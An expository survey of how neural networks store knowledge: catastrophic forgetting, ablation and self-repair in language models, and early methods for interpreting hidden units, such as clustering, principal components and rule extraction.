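French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, proposed that forgetting is a direct consequence of overlap between hidden patterns, and gave a way to measure it. For two patterns a and b over n hidden units, take the smaller activation at each unit and average the results:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ min(aᵢ, bᵢ)

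French's example is the pair (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2). Taking the smaller value for each unit gives 0.2, 0.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which average to an overlap of 0.3. Three quarters of this overlap comes from the third unit, which is highly active in both patterns. The overlap is zero exactly when no unit is active in both patterns, and then learning one pattern can't interfere with the other through the weights leading out of the hidden layer.

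To reduce overlap, French "sharpened" the hidden patterns during training. The k most active units move a fraction α of the way towards 1, and every other unit loses a fraction α of its activation. With k = 1 and α = 0.2, the pattern (0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.5) becomes (0.68, 0.40, 0.32, 0.40). The network adjusts the weights into the hidden layer to reduce the difference between the original and sharpened patterns, then does an ordinary step of back-propagation. Over many steps, the network comes to represent each item with only a few hidden units.

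French trained networks with eight input, eight hidden and eight output units on eleven associations, then on a twelfth, and measured how long it took to relearn one of the first eleven. Relearning took an average of 330 cycles without sharpening, 81 with one unit sharpened and 53 with two. The average rose to 175 with three units and 326 with four. The measured overlap generally rose and fell with the relearning time. French stopped each run at 500 cycles, so the longer averages may be underestimates.

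French expected sharpened networks to generalize less well, because fewer units contribute to each answer, but had not yet measured the loss. The 1999 review reports that later studies of sparse hidden patterns found poorer generalization and discrimination.

Murre analysed Ratcliff's first simulations and traced nearly all the interference to overlap in the hidden layer, which supports French's explanation. Learning a new pattern could wipe out most of an earlier one even if the two shared only two active hidden units. A larger hidden layer doesn't help because about half the hidden units in an ordinary back-propagation network are active for any input, so adding units also adds overlap.

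### A fast learner and a slow one

People seldom forget in this way, although the brain also seems to store what it learns in connections that many memories share. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, suggested that the brain avoids the problem by using two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, quickly stores particular events in sparse patterns that overlap little. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, learns slowly and extracts what many experiences have in common. Each time the hippocampus reactivates a recent memory, the connections in the neocortex change slightly, so new material is gradually mixed with other experience.

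The main evidence comes from amnesia. Damage to the hippocampus and nearby areas disrupts recent memories and spares old ones, and in some severe cases the affected period goes back 15 years or more. In three animal studies, animals with the damage remembered an experience better if more time had passed between the experience and the damage, so something must have strengthened the memory outside the hippocampus in the meantime. If a memory had two copies and one faded faster, that would explain some of this pattern, but not why the animals remembered better after a longer delay.

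McClelland and colleagues illustrated the need for slow learning with a network already trained on facts about plants and animals, such as that robins can fly. They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but can't fly. When they trained it on the penguin alone, it learned quickly but began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that can't fly. When they mixed the penguin in with the original facts, the network took much longer to learn about it, but this did almost no harm to its earlier learning.

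Some evidence from rats seems to conflict with this account. The 1999 review describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds into a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They showed no sign that their earlier learning helped them relearn the 40-second interval faster. Rats that had first learned both intervals together switched between them quickly. If the first group had lost the earlier interval, then the hippocampus, which rats have, does not always prevent catastrophic forgetting. But the review calls this only one reasonable interpretation.

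On this theory, the brain has at least two parts with different functions, but the neocortex still superposes what it learns. Interference can thus favor the development of separate parts that still use shared storage internally.

### Whether forgetting reveals shared storage

A network can store two items in the same weights without forgetting either. In the perpendicular case of the two-weight example, learning the new item changes both weights, so each weight contains a contribution from both items, but the output for the old item stays at exactly 1. Interleaving gives the same result when the items overlap. The final weights are (−0.4, 1.55), and the second is the sum of 1.25 from the old item and 0.3 from the new one.

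Larger simulations support this. Hetherington and Seidenberg trained a network on the ones, twos, threes, fours and fives in overlapping stages, so that each set stayed in training for a while after the next began. The ones no longer appeared in the fifth stage, but at the end of it the network still got 12 or 13 of the 13 ones right. Murre found that overlapping stages helped much less with random patterns, which have no common structure. For those, rehearsing three or four randomly chosen old patterns with each new one worked.

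A network can rehearse without the old items. Anthony Robins showed in 1995 that a network keeps much of what it knew if random inputs, paired with the outputs it already gives for them, are mixed in with the new training items. These invented pairs work less well than the real ones. Pretraining can also protect a network. The 1999 review cites a study by McRae and Hetherington in which catastrophic interference disappeared when the network was first trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain, because new items then resembled what it already knew.

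A lack of forgetting can also be misleading. Networks like Ratcliff's may learn so many patterns that they can copy any input. Such a network passes every test of its old items, but it would also falsely recognize items it was never trained on.

Forgetting does not prove that a network stores items in superposition. A table with one slot per item also loses an entry when a new one replaces it. In a network, the forgetting may come from a change in the readout, the last steps that turn stored knowledge into an answer. Suppose new training raises the constant input to one output unit until that unit is always on. Every old answer that needs the unit off is now wrong, but resetting that one input would restore them all, because the weights that distinguish the old items from each other haven't changed.

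Hetherington and Seidenberg tested whether their network retained any knowledge of the ones by measuring how fast it relearned them. After training on the twos, the network got only 12.5 percent of the ones right. Three rounds of retraining raised this to 86.3 percent, and five to 97.5 percent. As a control, they compared the ones with the threes, which the network had never seen and which are equally hard for an untrained network. Over the first 25 rounds, the network learned the ones faster than the threes, so it had kept something specific to the ones. But over the first five rounds, it did about equally well on both, so much of the quick recovery may reflect a general readiness to learn additions. The 1999 review also reports more severe forgetting in other cases.

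Relearning also has a weakness as a test, because retraining on an item can teach it again. Retraining on some of the forgotten items and testing the others is more informative. If the others also recover, the network must have kept information about them, unless their answers follow from those of the retrained items.

### Forgetting in language models

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) used this kind of test in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*. They trained a model on invented biographies and taught it to answer questions about the people in them. When they then trained it on new people, its accuracy on the old ones fell from nearly 100 percent to about 10 percent within the first 150 steps. Brief retraining on some of the old people restored most of the accuracy on the rest. The retraining could not have supplied the missing answers, because one invented person's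 birthplace can't be inferred from another's. The early training on new people had therefore mostly disrupted the model's way of answering the questions.

This result removes one reason to think that new facts overwrite old ones whenever they share weights. It does not show that the biographies were stored in separate weights. A large set of shared weights can undergo many small changes and still store the old facts, particularly if the changes are nearly perpendicular to the directions that encode those facts.

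In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tried to limit how much new facts share weights with existing knowledge. Their model has a memory layer, a large pool of trainable slots, and uses only a few slots for each token. To teach it new facts, they updated only the slots it used heavily for those facts and little for ordinary training text. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions, then fell by 11 percent, compared with 89 percent when they updated all the weights to learn the same facts equally well. With LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, the score fell by 71 percent.

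The LoRA result suggests that the number of trained weights matters less than how much other inputs depend on them. LoRA trains few weights, but its added matrices affect every token, whereas most tokens never use a given memory slot. French's sharpened networks avoided interference in a similar way, by making different items use different units. The low figure for the memory layer shows that a model can keep new facts largely separate from old knowledge when it is designed with separate places to store them. Ordinary transformers have no such slots, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much their existing knowledge is shared.

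## What damage to a network shows

Researchers can damage a trained network by removing or silencing some of its units or weights, which they call ablation or lesioning. The PDP group expected performance to decline gradually under such damage, but a gradual decline may not mean that the network's knowledge is spread over all its parts.

The rose-and-steak network behaves as this inference requires. Setting the weight from the fourth sight unit to the first smell unit to zero means that smell unit gets −0.5 instead of −1 for both the rose and the steak. The signs are still correct, but the network's recall of both items is slightly weaker.

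A network with one unit per item declines gradually on average, as a superposed network does. If it stores a thousand words and loses a hundred units at random, its score drops by only 10 percent. The difference appears only in the scores for individual words. The network with one unit per word loses a hundred words completely and keeps the other nine hundred intact, whereas a superposed network would do slightly worse on many words at once.

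### Three ways to survive damage

A network may keep working after damage because many parts each supply a little of the answer, because it has spare copies, or because the remaining parts change what they do. The table compares these cases for two parts, P and Q, when the full output is 1. With spread-out coding, each part supplies half. With copies, each part sends 1, and the readout caps the total at 1. With compensation, Q sends nothing while P is active and 0.7 when P is missing.

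| | Loss without P | Loss without Q | Loss without both | What Q sends once P is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out coding | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, as before |
| Redundant copies | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, as before |
| Compensation | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.7, up from 0 |

The interaction between P and Q (the loss from removing both, minus the losses from removing each alone) is 0 for spread-out coding, 1 for copies and 0.7 for compensation. Removing parts in pairs distinguishes spread-out coding from the other two, but telling copies from compensation requires recording what Q does after P is removed. Compensation counts towards integration because Q's contribution depends on the state of P, whereas a copy sends the same signal whether or not P is there.

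### Selective deficits

People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage, may read *river* as "ocean", and they also confuse words that look alike. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, point out that these and several other symptoms occur together in virtually all known patients, and that researchers had no good explanation for this. If each symptom came from damage to its own part of the brain, some patients should have only one of them. In 1991 Hinton and Shallice trained a recurrent network to go from a word's spelling to its meaning. When they damaged it, it made both visual and semantic errors. Several symptoms can thus arise from damage to one network that has no separate part for each.

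Damage can also impair one ability and spare another. If one patient does much worse on task A than on task B, A may simply be harder. A second patient with the reverse pattern rules that out, and neuropsychologists call the pair a double dissociation. They have often taken it as evidence that the two tasks use separate mechanisms. Chater's *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* challenges this inference with two tasks whose mechanisms overlap almost completely. If each task relies on even one small part that the other doesn't use, a patient with damage to one of these parts and a patient with damage to the other will together show a double dissociation.

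Farah (1994), in *Neuropsychological inference with an interactive brain*, argued that the locality assumption is probably false in general. This assumption holds that after damage the intact parts go on working as they did before, which rules out compensation. Farah considered selective deficits in knowledge of living things, in moving visual attention away from a location, and in conscious recognition of faces. For each, she offered a network of interacting units that developed a similar deficit after local damage. According to LibreTexts' account of the argument, such networks are distributed by definition, so one cannot infer from a selective deficit that a patient has lost a local function.

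The weak point is "by definition", because a trained network whose parts interact strongly can violate the locality assumption and still have specialized units. In *Functional localization and double dissociations*, Medler, Dawson and Kingstone (2005) objected that Farah's own models relied on specialized parts that their designers had either assumed or built in. They set out to test whether networks would develop specialized units by themselves, and whether damage to those units would explain the deficits.

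### Sixteen hidden units, one at a time

Medler and colleagues' first task used patterns of eight bits. The rule was to copy the input, and the sub-rule was to flip the last three bits if the first four were all zeros or all ones. They trained twenty networks, each with 16 hidden units, then silenced one hidden unit at a time and counted the errors.

Each network had 16 units. On average, silencing a unit had no effect for 2.6 of them, hurt both kinds of pattern about equally for 4.8, hurt sub-rule patterns more for another 4.8, and hurt rule patterns more for 3.9. These networks therefore produced double dissociations without any built-in modules.

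In one network, Medler and colleagues also worked out what each unit responded to. Ten units each encoded a single input bit, and silencing them generally caused more errors on the rule patterns than on the sub-rule patterns. Three encoded the sub-rule patterns, and silencing any one of these made the error rate on the sub-rule 31 to 50 percentage points higher than on the rule. The researchers could not identify a function for the last three, and silencing them made little or no difference. Across units, the number of errors after silencing a unit rose with a measure of how local its function was (R² = 0.78).

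That measure was the variance of the unit's activation over all the patterns. A unit whose activation hardly varies carries little information about the input, so some correlation between variance and errors is likely whatever the unit does. The matches between particular functions and particular deficits are better evidence.

Results were less clear on a second task, classifying logical arguments. In one network with nine hidden units, silencing unit 6 caused 192 errors on "not both" arguments and none on any other kind. Silencing unit 5 caused errors only on "if … then" arguments, yet inspection showed that it also responded to "not both", so anyone who had seen only the deficit would have misjudged its function. The units in that network had a bell-shaped response to their net input. In a network with ordinary S-shaped units, damage was less selective, and the correlation between variance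 and total errors was weak and not significant.

Medler and colleagues conclude that a model needs some localization of function to produce a double dissociation, but that the deficits do not map one-to-one onto the functions. Their results are also compatible with superposed storage. A unit that encodes one bit is local with respect to bits, but it helps to represent every pattern the network has learned. Damage to that unit can be selective even though the patterns share units.

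### Removing layers from language models

If a transformer loses one layer, the others can still add their outputs to the shared vector. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) deleted layers one at a time and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other barely raised perplexity. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that models kept 72 to 95 percent of their prediction accuracy when one layer was deleted or two adjacent layers were swapped.

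This could mean that the layers are copies of each other. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) tested that more directly. A replacement test copies one layer's weights over another's, so the first layer runs twice and the second doesn't run. An interchange test swaps the two layers, so both still run. If the layers were exact copies, neither test would change the output. In GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, replacement changed the output probabilities only slightly for 98 of the 276 pairs, and the pairs with the smallest changes were nearly all in layers 4 to 8. No other layer could substitute for the first or last layer.

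Similar activations were a poor guide to which layers a model can spare. When Garcia removed the layer of the newer Qwen3-8B that a standard similarity measure ranked as most redundant, perplexity rose by 9.6 percent. Removing the layer selected by the interchange test raised it by only 2.5 percent. With three layers removed, the increases were 24.3 and 10.2 percent, respectively. Some middle layers are nearly copies of one another, but many layers with similar activations have different functions.

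### When a few neurons are enough

A language model can keep working after losing a whole layer, yet fail when a few particular neurons are silenced. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added noise to a model's input, ranked its neurons by how much their activations changed, and silenced them in that order until performance collapsed. In Qwen2.5-72B, silencing three neurons raised perplexity from about 10 to 22,000 and reduced the model's score to zero on all seven benchmarks tested. Across 21 models, the number needed ranged from 3 to 45. Most of these neurons were in the feedforward blocks of the outer layers. When the researchers silenced up to a thousand neurons at random instead, perplexity rose gradually.

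For two small models they also tried every combination of the four critical neurons. These are the results for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Neurons silenced | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | about 1.6 million |

Any one of the four neurons is nearly enough on its own, which looks more like redundancy than the tightly coupled circuit Qin and colleagues describe. If each neuron depended critically on the others, as they say, losing one should disable the rest. The result would also fit compensation, and the experiment can't distinguish redundancy from compensation because they did not record what the surviving neurons did.

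Some single weights are also critical. *Rethinking the Role of Tensor Decompositions in Post-Training LLM Compression* (2026) notes that removing one weight from a model can raise its perplexity by several orders of magnitude. Researchers call these super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that they are critical in two OLMo models. In two other models, removing the largest weights had no effect, so size alone doesn't identify super weights.

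Every ability can depend on a weight that stores none of them, just as every program on a computer depends on a power cable that contains no programs. Critical neurons are therefore not evidence against superposed storage. But they limit what gradual decline under random damage can show, because random damage will almost always miss them. Most layer-deletion experiments also provide little evidence about storage, since they report a score for text as a whole. To learn whether two facts share a part, researchers would have to remove the part and score each fact separately.

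### Self-repair

Researchers can check the locality assumption directly in a language model, because they can record every activation before and after the damage. The usual measure starts from the logit, the score that the model gives each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. A part's direct effect is the amount that its own output adds to the logit of the correct token. Then

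self-repair = change in logit − change in the part's direct effect

Suppose an attention head (one of several working in parallel in an attention block) adds 0.5 to the correct logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues ablated whole attention layers in a model with seven billion weights, using 1,209 prompts about facts. After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more. Late feedforward layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. In the middle of the network, these responses restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. The model had trained without dropout, which disables random units during training, so it had not learned to cope with missing parts through dropout.

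Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads on ordinary text. They found self-repair in models of several families, but it varied greatly from one token to the next and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Part of it came from normalization. Before the final readout, a model divides its vector by a number S that grows with the vector's length. Without the head, the vector is usually shorter and the divisor is a smaller number, S′, so everything left in the vector counts for more:

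change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31. Normalization offsets 0.19 of the 0.5, even though no other part changes its output. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that normalization offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) accounts for self-repair almost exactly on one task. The task is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some heads retrieve the name and others suppress it. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 logits of repair. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of this, and other heads and feedforward layers supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for normalization.

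In Pythia-410M, the researchers removed retrieval heads that contributed 0.80 logits to the model's preference for the right name, but that preference ended up slightly stronger than before. When they prevented the repair by holding the suppressing heads and the main backup heads at their original outputs, 0.73 logits of the damage reached the output. The intact parts had not kept working as before, so the locality assumption fails in this case.

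Larger models compensated less for damage. When the removed heads had contributed 0.5 logits, Pythia-410M recovered the whole loss, but Pythia-12B still lost about 0.38. The larger model had much less suppression to release. Holding its backup heads fixed raised the loss by 0.30 logits in a test with somewhat heavier damage, so those heads still helped.

### Reaction or standing opposition

The word "repair" suggests that some parts wait in reserve and switch on when others fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied four models with seven to nine billion weights, which had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the signal for the answer. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength λ from +1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the signal for the opposite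 answer), and measured how much a later part r contributed to the correct answer. The contribution lay close to a straight line:

Eᵣ(λ) = ownᵣ + γᵣλ

A part with ownᵣ = 0.5 and γᵣ = −1 contributes −0.5 at normal signal strength, so it counts against the correct answer. When the signal is removed, it contributes +0.5. An ablation study would record this change as a repair of 1.0, although the part has followed the same rule throughout. If a part switched on only after a loss, its contribution would instead stay flat and then rise.

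Of the 81 later parts that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the response they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. However, the interventions differ, because deleting a head usually shortens the vector, while reversing a signal may not. The 81 parts are also a selected group, because each promotes or suppresses words related to truth or falsity.

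These results make self-repair weaker evidence of integration. Each part's contribution depends on the state of other parts, as integration requires. But if a part's slope is fixed, the part has a stable function, as the enzyme in yeast does, and the rest of the network only supplies its input. The case for integration would be much stronger if the same part had different slopes in different tasks, but Ahmad and colleagues measured the slopes in their four models on only one task.

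## Early attempts to read hidden units

Ablation shows how much a network depends on a part, but not necessarily what the part responds to. Connectionists tried to find this out from the start. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky complained that anyone who looks inside a network sees only "a big pile of goo". They were describing a difficulty that they then tried to overcome, but Dawson takes them to claim that networks contain nothing else. His reply, in LibreTexts' *Architectural Connectionism*, is that detailed interpretations are possible. The early methods differ mainly in what they treat as a part: a unit, a group of activation patterns, a direction or a rule.

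### Single units

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian, with 12 people in each. Given a person and a relationship, such as *Colin* and *has-aunt*, the network had to turn on the output units for the right people. It had 24 input units for people and 12 for relationships. Each set fed its own group of 6 hidden units. Both groups fed a layer of 12 units, which fed a layer of 6, which fed the 24 output units. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input represented every pair of people as equally similar, and the network could only learn to group people from the facts about who is related to whom.

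Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the family trees, for 1,500 passes, and then inspected the weights into the six person units. One unit mainly separated English people from Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with intermediate activity for the middle generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. None encoded sex, probably because each relationship word already determines the sex of the answer. One of the six relationship units only predicted that sex. In two runs from different starting weights, the network got all four remaining facts right in one run and three in the other.

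A small trained network can have readable parts that nobody designed. These parts represent properties such as generation locally, in single units, and each person as a pattern distributed across several units. The effect of a readable unit can still depend on context. The answer to *has-husband* is someone of the same generation, while *has-father* requires someone from the generation before, so the same activity in the generation unit has to favour different people depending on the relationship.

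Hinton also made the weights easier to read by shrinking every weight by 0.2 percent after each update, so that only useful weights stayed large. Because this penalizes the sum of the squared weights, it sometimes splits one unit's function between two units with half-sized weights, since 2 × (w/2)² is half of w². The number of units that share a function therefore depends partly on the training procedure.

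A unit can have a large weight and still matter little to the network's performance. Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it, and found a quick way to estimate it. In one task, the network needed only input A, but input B was also correlated with the answer. B's connection had an average weight of 1.23, compared with 3.15 for A, yet B's relevance was close to zero.

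They also trained networks with four inputs and two hidden units on a rule with an exception. The rule was that the output should be on if inputs A and B are both on, and the exception was that it should also be on if all four inputs are off. One hidden unit learned to detect the rule and the other the exception, with average relevances of 1.49 and 0.17 over 100 runs. Rumelhart and McClelland's miniature past-tense network had no hidden units, and its exception shared weights with the regular cases. The network's design can evidently affect whether an exception gets its own part of the network.

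In the 1990s, Dawson's group looked for divisions within the range of a single hidden unit's activity. They used hidden units with a bell-shaped response, recorded each unit's activation for every training input, and plotted the activations as dots. The dots often fell into separate bands, and the inputs in a band often shared some property. For example, suppose a unit has weights of +1 and −1 from two on-off inputs, and its activation is exp(−π × net²), where net is its net input. If the inputs match, the net input is 0 and the activation is 1. If they differ, the net input is +1 or −1 and the activation is about 0.04 either way. One band therefore contains the matching inputs and the other contains the mismatched ones. An S-shaped unit with these weights would give 0.5 for a match and either 0.73 or 0.27 for a mismatch, so the mismatches would not share a band.

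A band shows what the unit distinguishes, but not whether the rest of the network uses that distinction. The group investigated the second question with a lesion test in 2005.

Recent research on language models has given some support to studying single units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons in feedforward blocks give as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders, which split activations into a larger set of directions. They used this result to trace circuits through neurons. Their work does not retest the methods of the 1980s. A sparse description needs only a few parts at a time, but people may not be able to name what those parts do.

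### Groups of activation patterns

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes NETtalk, a network that converts English spelling into speech sounds. It reads text through a window of seven letters and outputs the sound of the middle one. It has 203 input units, 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights, including thresholds. Sejnowski and Rosenberg analysed a network that had learned to choose the right sound 95 percent of the time on the thousand most common English words. Each input strongly activated about a fifth of the hidden units. One hidden unit responded only to vowels, but most helped represent several regularities between spelling and sound.

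Sejnowski and Rosenberg therefore compared whole patterns of hidden activation. For each pairing of a letter with a sound, such as *c* pronounced as in *cat*, they averaged the activations over all its occurrences. This gave 79 vectors of 80 numbers each. A clustering procedure then joined the closest vectors into groups, and the closest groups into larger ones, until all the vectors belonged to a single tree.

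The main division in the tree separated all the vowels from all the consonants. Below that, vowels grouped mainly by letter, and consonants more by how similar they sounded. Sejnowski and Rosenberg repeated the analysis on three networks with different random starting weights. The trained weights were completely different, and no unit in one network matched a unit in another, but the trees were the same apart from some details.

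Clustering produces a tree from any set of vectors, even random ones, so the clean division and its repetition across networks are better evidence than the tree itself. Some of the structure may come from the input. Two windows with the same middle letter share an active input unit, so even an untrained network would give them somewhat similar hidden patterns. That could help explain why vowels grouped by letter. It doesn't explain well why consonants grouped by sound, because the input code treats all letters as equally different.

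Cluster analysis groups network states but doesn't identify which units or weights produce them. Researchers also tried other statistical methods. *Revealing the Structure of NETtalk's Internal Representations* (Rosenberg, 1987) used factor analysis alongside clustering, to look for a few dimensions behind many correlated measurements. *Internal Representations of a Connectionist Model of Reading Aloud* (Bullinaria, 1994) applied clustering and three other methods to a single reading model.

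### Directions in activation space

A tree that groups similar states also doesn't show how a network moves between them. Elman (1991) studied this in *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, using a recurrent network with 70 hidden units that predicted the next word of a sentence. At each step the network received the current word and a copy of its own previous hidden activations. The vocabulary had only about two dozen items, but the sentences could contain relative clauses. In *boys who Mary chases feed cats*, the network has to keep track of the plural *boys* through *Mary chases* to predict *feed* rather than *feeds*.

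Elman recorded the hidden vector after every word and applied principal component analysis, which finds perpendicular directions and orders them by how much the vectors vary along each. Position along the second direction showed whether the main subject was singular or plural. For *boy who boys chase chases boy* and *boys who boys chase chase boy*, the positions differed throughout the identical relative clause, then converged at the main verb, after which the network no longer needed this information.

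The first and third directions together separated subjects from objects, and verbs by whether they take an object. Along the first and eleventh directions, a relative clause followed much the same path as a main clause, but shifted to one side. Each further level of embedding added another shift, until the pattern deteriorated after about three levels. The same word put the network in different states depending on its place in the sentence, but the differences were regular enough to describe.

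Principal component analysis finds directions with high variance, which may not be the ones the network relies on most. It can also fail when two features are rotated by 45 degrees across two units. If the features are independent and equally variable, every direction in the plane has the same variance, so the method cannot identify the right pair. It also cannot find more than 70 directions in a layer of 70 units, so it could not separate a larger number of overlapping features. Elman only observed the network. To show that the second direction controls the verb, he would have had to change the network's position along it and check whether the predicted verb changed.

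An active unit has little effect if its outgoing weight is small. Sanger's contribution analysis, from 1989, takes this into account. Shultz and Elman, in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*, give the definition:

contribution = activation × outgoing weight × sign of the target

Sanger calculated how much each hidden unit contributed to each output unit, for every input, in a small version of NETtalk. The size of a contribution is the hidden unit's activation multiplied by its weight to the output unit, so a unit with an activation of 0.3 and a weight of 2 contributes more (0.6) than one with an activation of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1 (0.09). A contribution is positive if it pushes the output towards the correct answer. Sanger then used principal component analysis to find patterns in the contributions. These patterns show how the computation of one output is divided among the hidden units,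 or what function a single hidden unit has.

Shultz and Elman extended the method to networks that add hidden units as they learn and have connections that skip layers. One task was to decide whether the sum or product of two digits was greater than, less than or equal to a third number. Some networks learned one operation and others learned both. The networks differed in their number of hidden units and in their components, but all separated the three answers. Those trained on both operations also distinguished addition from multiplication.

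Shultz and Elman's hardest task was telling apart two interlocking spirals, which had taken 12 to 19 hidden units in earlier work. Their analysis made opposite points on the two spirals look alike, although the network classified them differently. They suspected that the sign of the target was obscuring part of the solution, and suggested leaving it out because a network has no access to the target when it computes its output. Without the sign, a contribution is very similar to the direct effect that researchers now measure in studies of self-repair.

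### Rules that count conditions

If every unit is either nearly on or nearly off, a unit turns on when the weights from its active inputs add up to more than its threshold. One way to turn this into rules is to list every set of inputs that is enough to turn the unit on, but the number of possible sets doubles with each added input. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) cites an earlier attempt that allowed at most four conditions per rule and still produced over 400 rules for a single output unit.

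Their own method looks for rules of the form "at least M of these N conditions hold". Suppose a unit has a threshold of 5 and weights of 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1 from inputs A, B and C, and 0.3 and 0.5 from D and E. The method has six steps:

1. Group weights of similar size. A, B and C form one group, and D and E another.
2. Replace each weight with its group's average, which gives 3.0 for A, B and C and 0.4 for D and E.
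3. Remove groups that can't affect whether the unit turns on. D and E add at most 0.8. With one of A, B and C active, the total is at most 3.8, and with two it is at least 6, so D and E never matter.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, to correct errors from the earlier steps. This unit needs no correction.
5. Write the unit as a weighted rule: it is on if 3.0 × (number of A, B and C active) is greater than 5.
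6. Simplify the rule to "at least 2 of A, B and C".

The rule agrees with the original unit on all 32 possible inputs. With a threshold of 5.95, it would be wrong on one of them, where only A and B are active and their original weights add up to 5.9. Retraining the threshold could not fix this, because averaging has made A, B and C interchangeable.

Towell and Shavlik tested the method on two problems in molecular biology. One was to recognize promoters, short stretches of DNA where a cell begins to read a gene. The promoter network had 228 input units and about 3,000 connections. On new examples, the rules were about as accurate as the networks, with no statistically significant difference on the promoter problem. From the rules, they could also see that the trained promoter network no longer used one part of the biological theory it started from, which concerned the twist of the DNA.

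Towell and Shavlik built their network from biologists' rules, with units for the concepts in those rules, and then trained it on examples. Their method relies on the assumption that training leaves the meaning of each unit roughly unchanged. Its success is good evidence that training can preserve parts supplied in advance, but much weaker evidence about whether a network with random starting weights would develop parts that fit such rules.

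### Automata from recurrent networks

A rule that describes a recurrent network has to take earlier inputs into account. A finite automaton does this with a list of states and, for each state and input symbol, the state that comes next. In the early 1990s, Lee Giles and colleagues extracted automata from small recurrent networks by dividing each hidden unit's range into intervals, which split the activation space into cells. Starting from the network's initial state, they fed in each possible symbol and noted which cell the network entered. Each new cell became a state of the automaton, and they repeated this from there until no new cells appeared. Finally, they merged states that led to the same outputs for every later sequence of inputs.

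For example, a network might have one hidden unit that tracks whether the network has read an odd number of 1s. The unit's activation stays between 0.1 and 0.3 if the number is even and between 0.7 and 0.9 if it is odd. Cutting the activation range at 0.5 gives two cells. Reading a 1 moves the network to the other cell, and reading a 0 keeps it in the same cell, so the automaton has two states. Finer cuts would produce extra states, which the final step would merge.

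The number of cells grows quickly with the number of hidden units. Splitting the range of each of Elman's 70 hidden units in two would give about 10²¹ cells, although the network would visit only a tiny fraction of them. If one cell contains activation vectors that later lead to different answers, the automaton will be wrong for some sequences.

An automaton that always gives the right answer can still leave out much of what the network represents. Elman describes an experiment in which Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland trained a recurrent network on sequences from a known automaton. The network's hidden patterns corresponded to the automaton's states but also recorded how the network had reached each state, which the task did not require. Merging equivalent states removes this kind of information.

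### Accuracy and fidelity

By 1995, researchers had developed enough methods of extracting rules from neural networks that Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle published a taxonomy of them. It classifies the methods partly by how much they use the network's internal structure. *Decompositional* methods, such as Towell and Shavlik's, extract rules from individual units and combine them. *Pedagogical* methods treat the network as a black box and learn rules from its outputs, and *eclectic* methods mix the two approaches. The taxonomy also covers the form of the rules, how much computation it takes to find them and whether the network needs special training.

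Andrews and colleagues judged the extracted rules by four measures. Accuracy is how often the rules classify new cases correctly, and fidelity is how well they reproduce the network's behaviour. Consistency is whether networks from different training runs yield rules that classify new cases the same way. Comprehensibility depends on the number of rules and the number of conditions in each.

Rules can be as accurate as a network without being faithful to it. Suppose a network gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and the rules also get 90 right but make their 10 mistakes on different questions. The two are equally accurate but agree on only 80 answers.

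Towell and Shavlik's rules agreed with the networks on 93 percent of training examples for one problem and 99 percent for the other. When the networks made mistakes, the rules gave the same answer only 31 and 10 percent of the time, respectively. Towell and Shavlik attribute such differences mainly to many small weights that the rules leave out but whose effects add up. Those small weights may be an important part of how the networks store knowledge.

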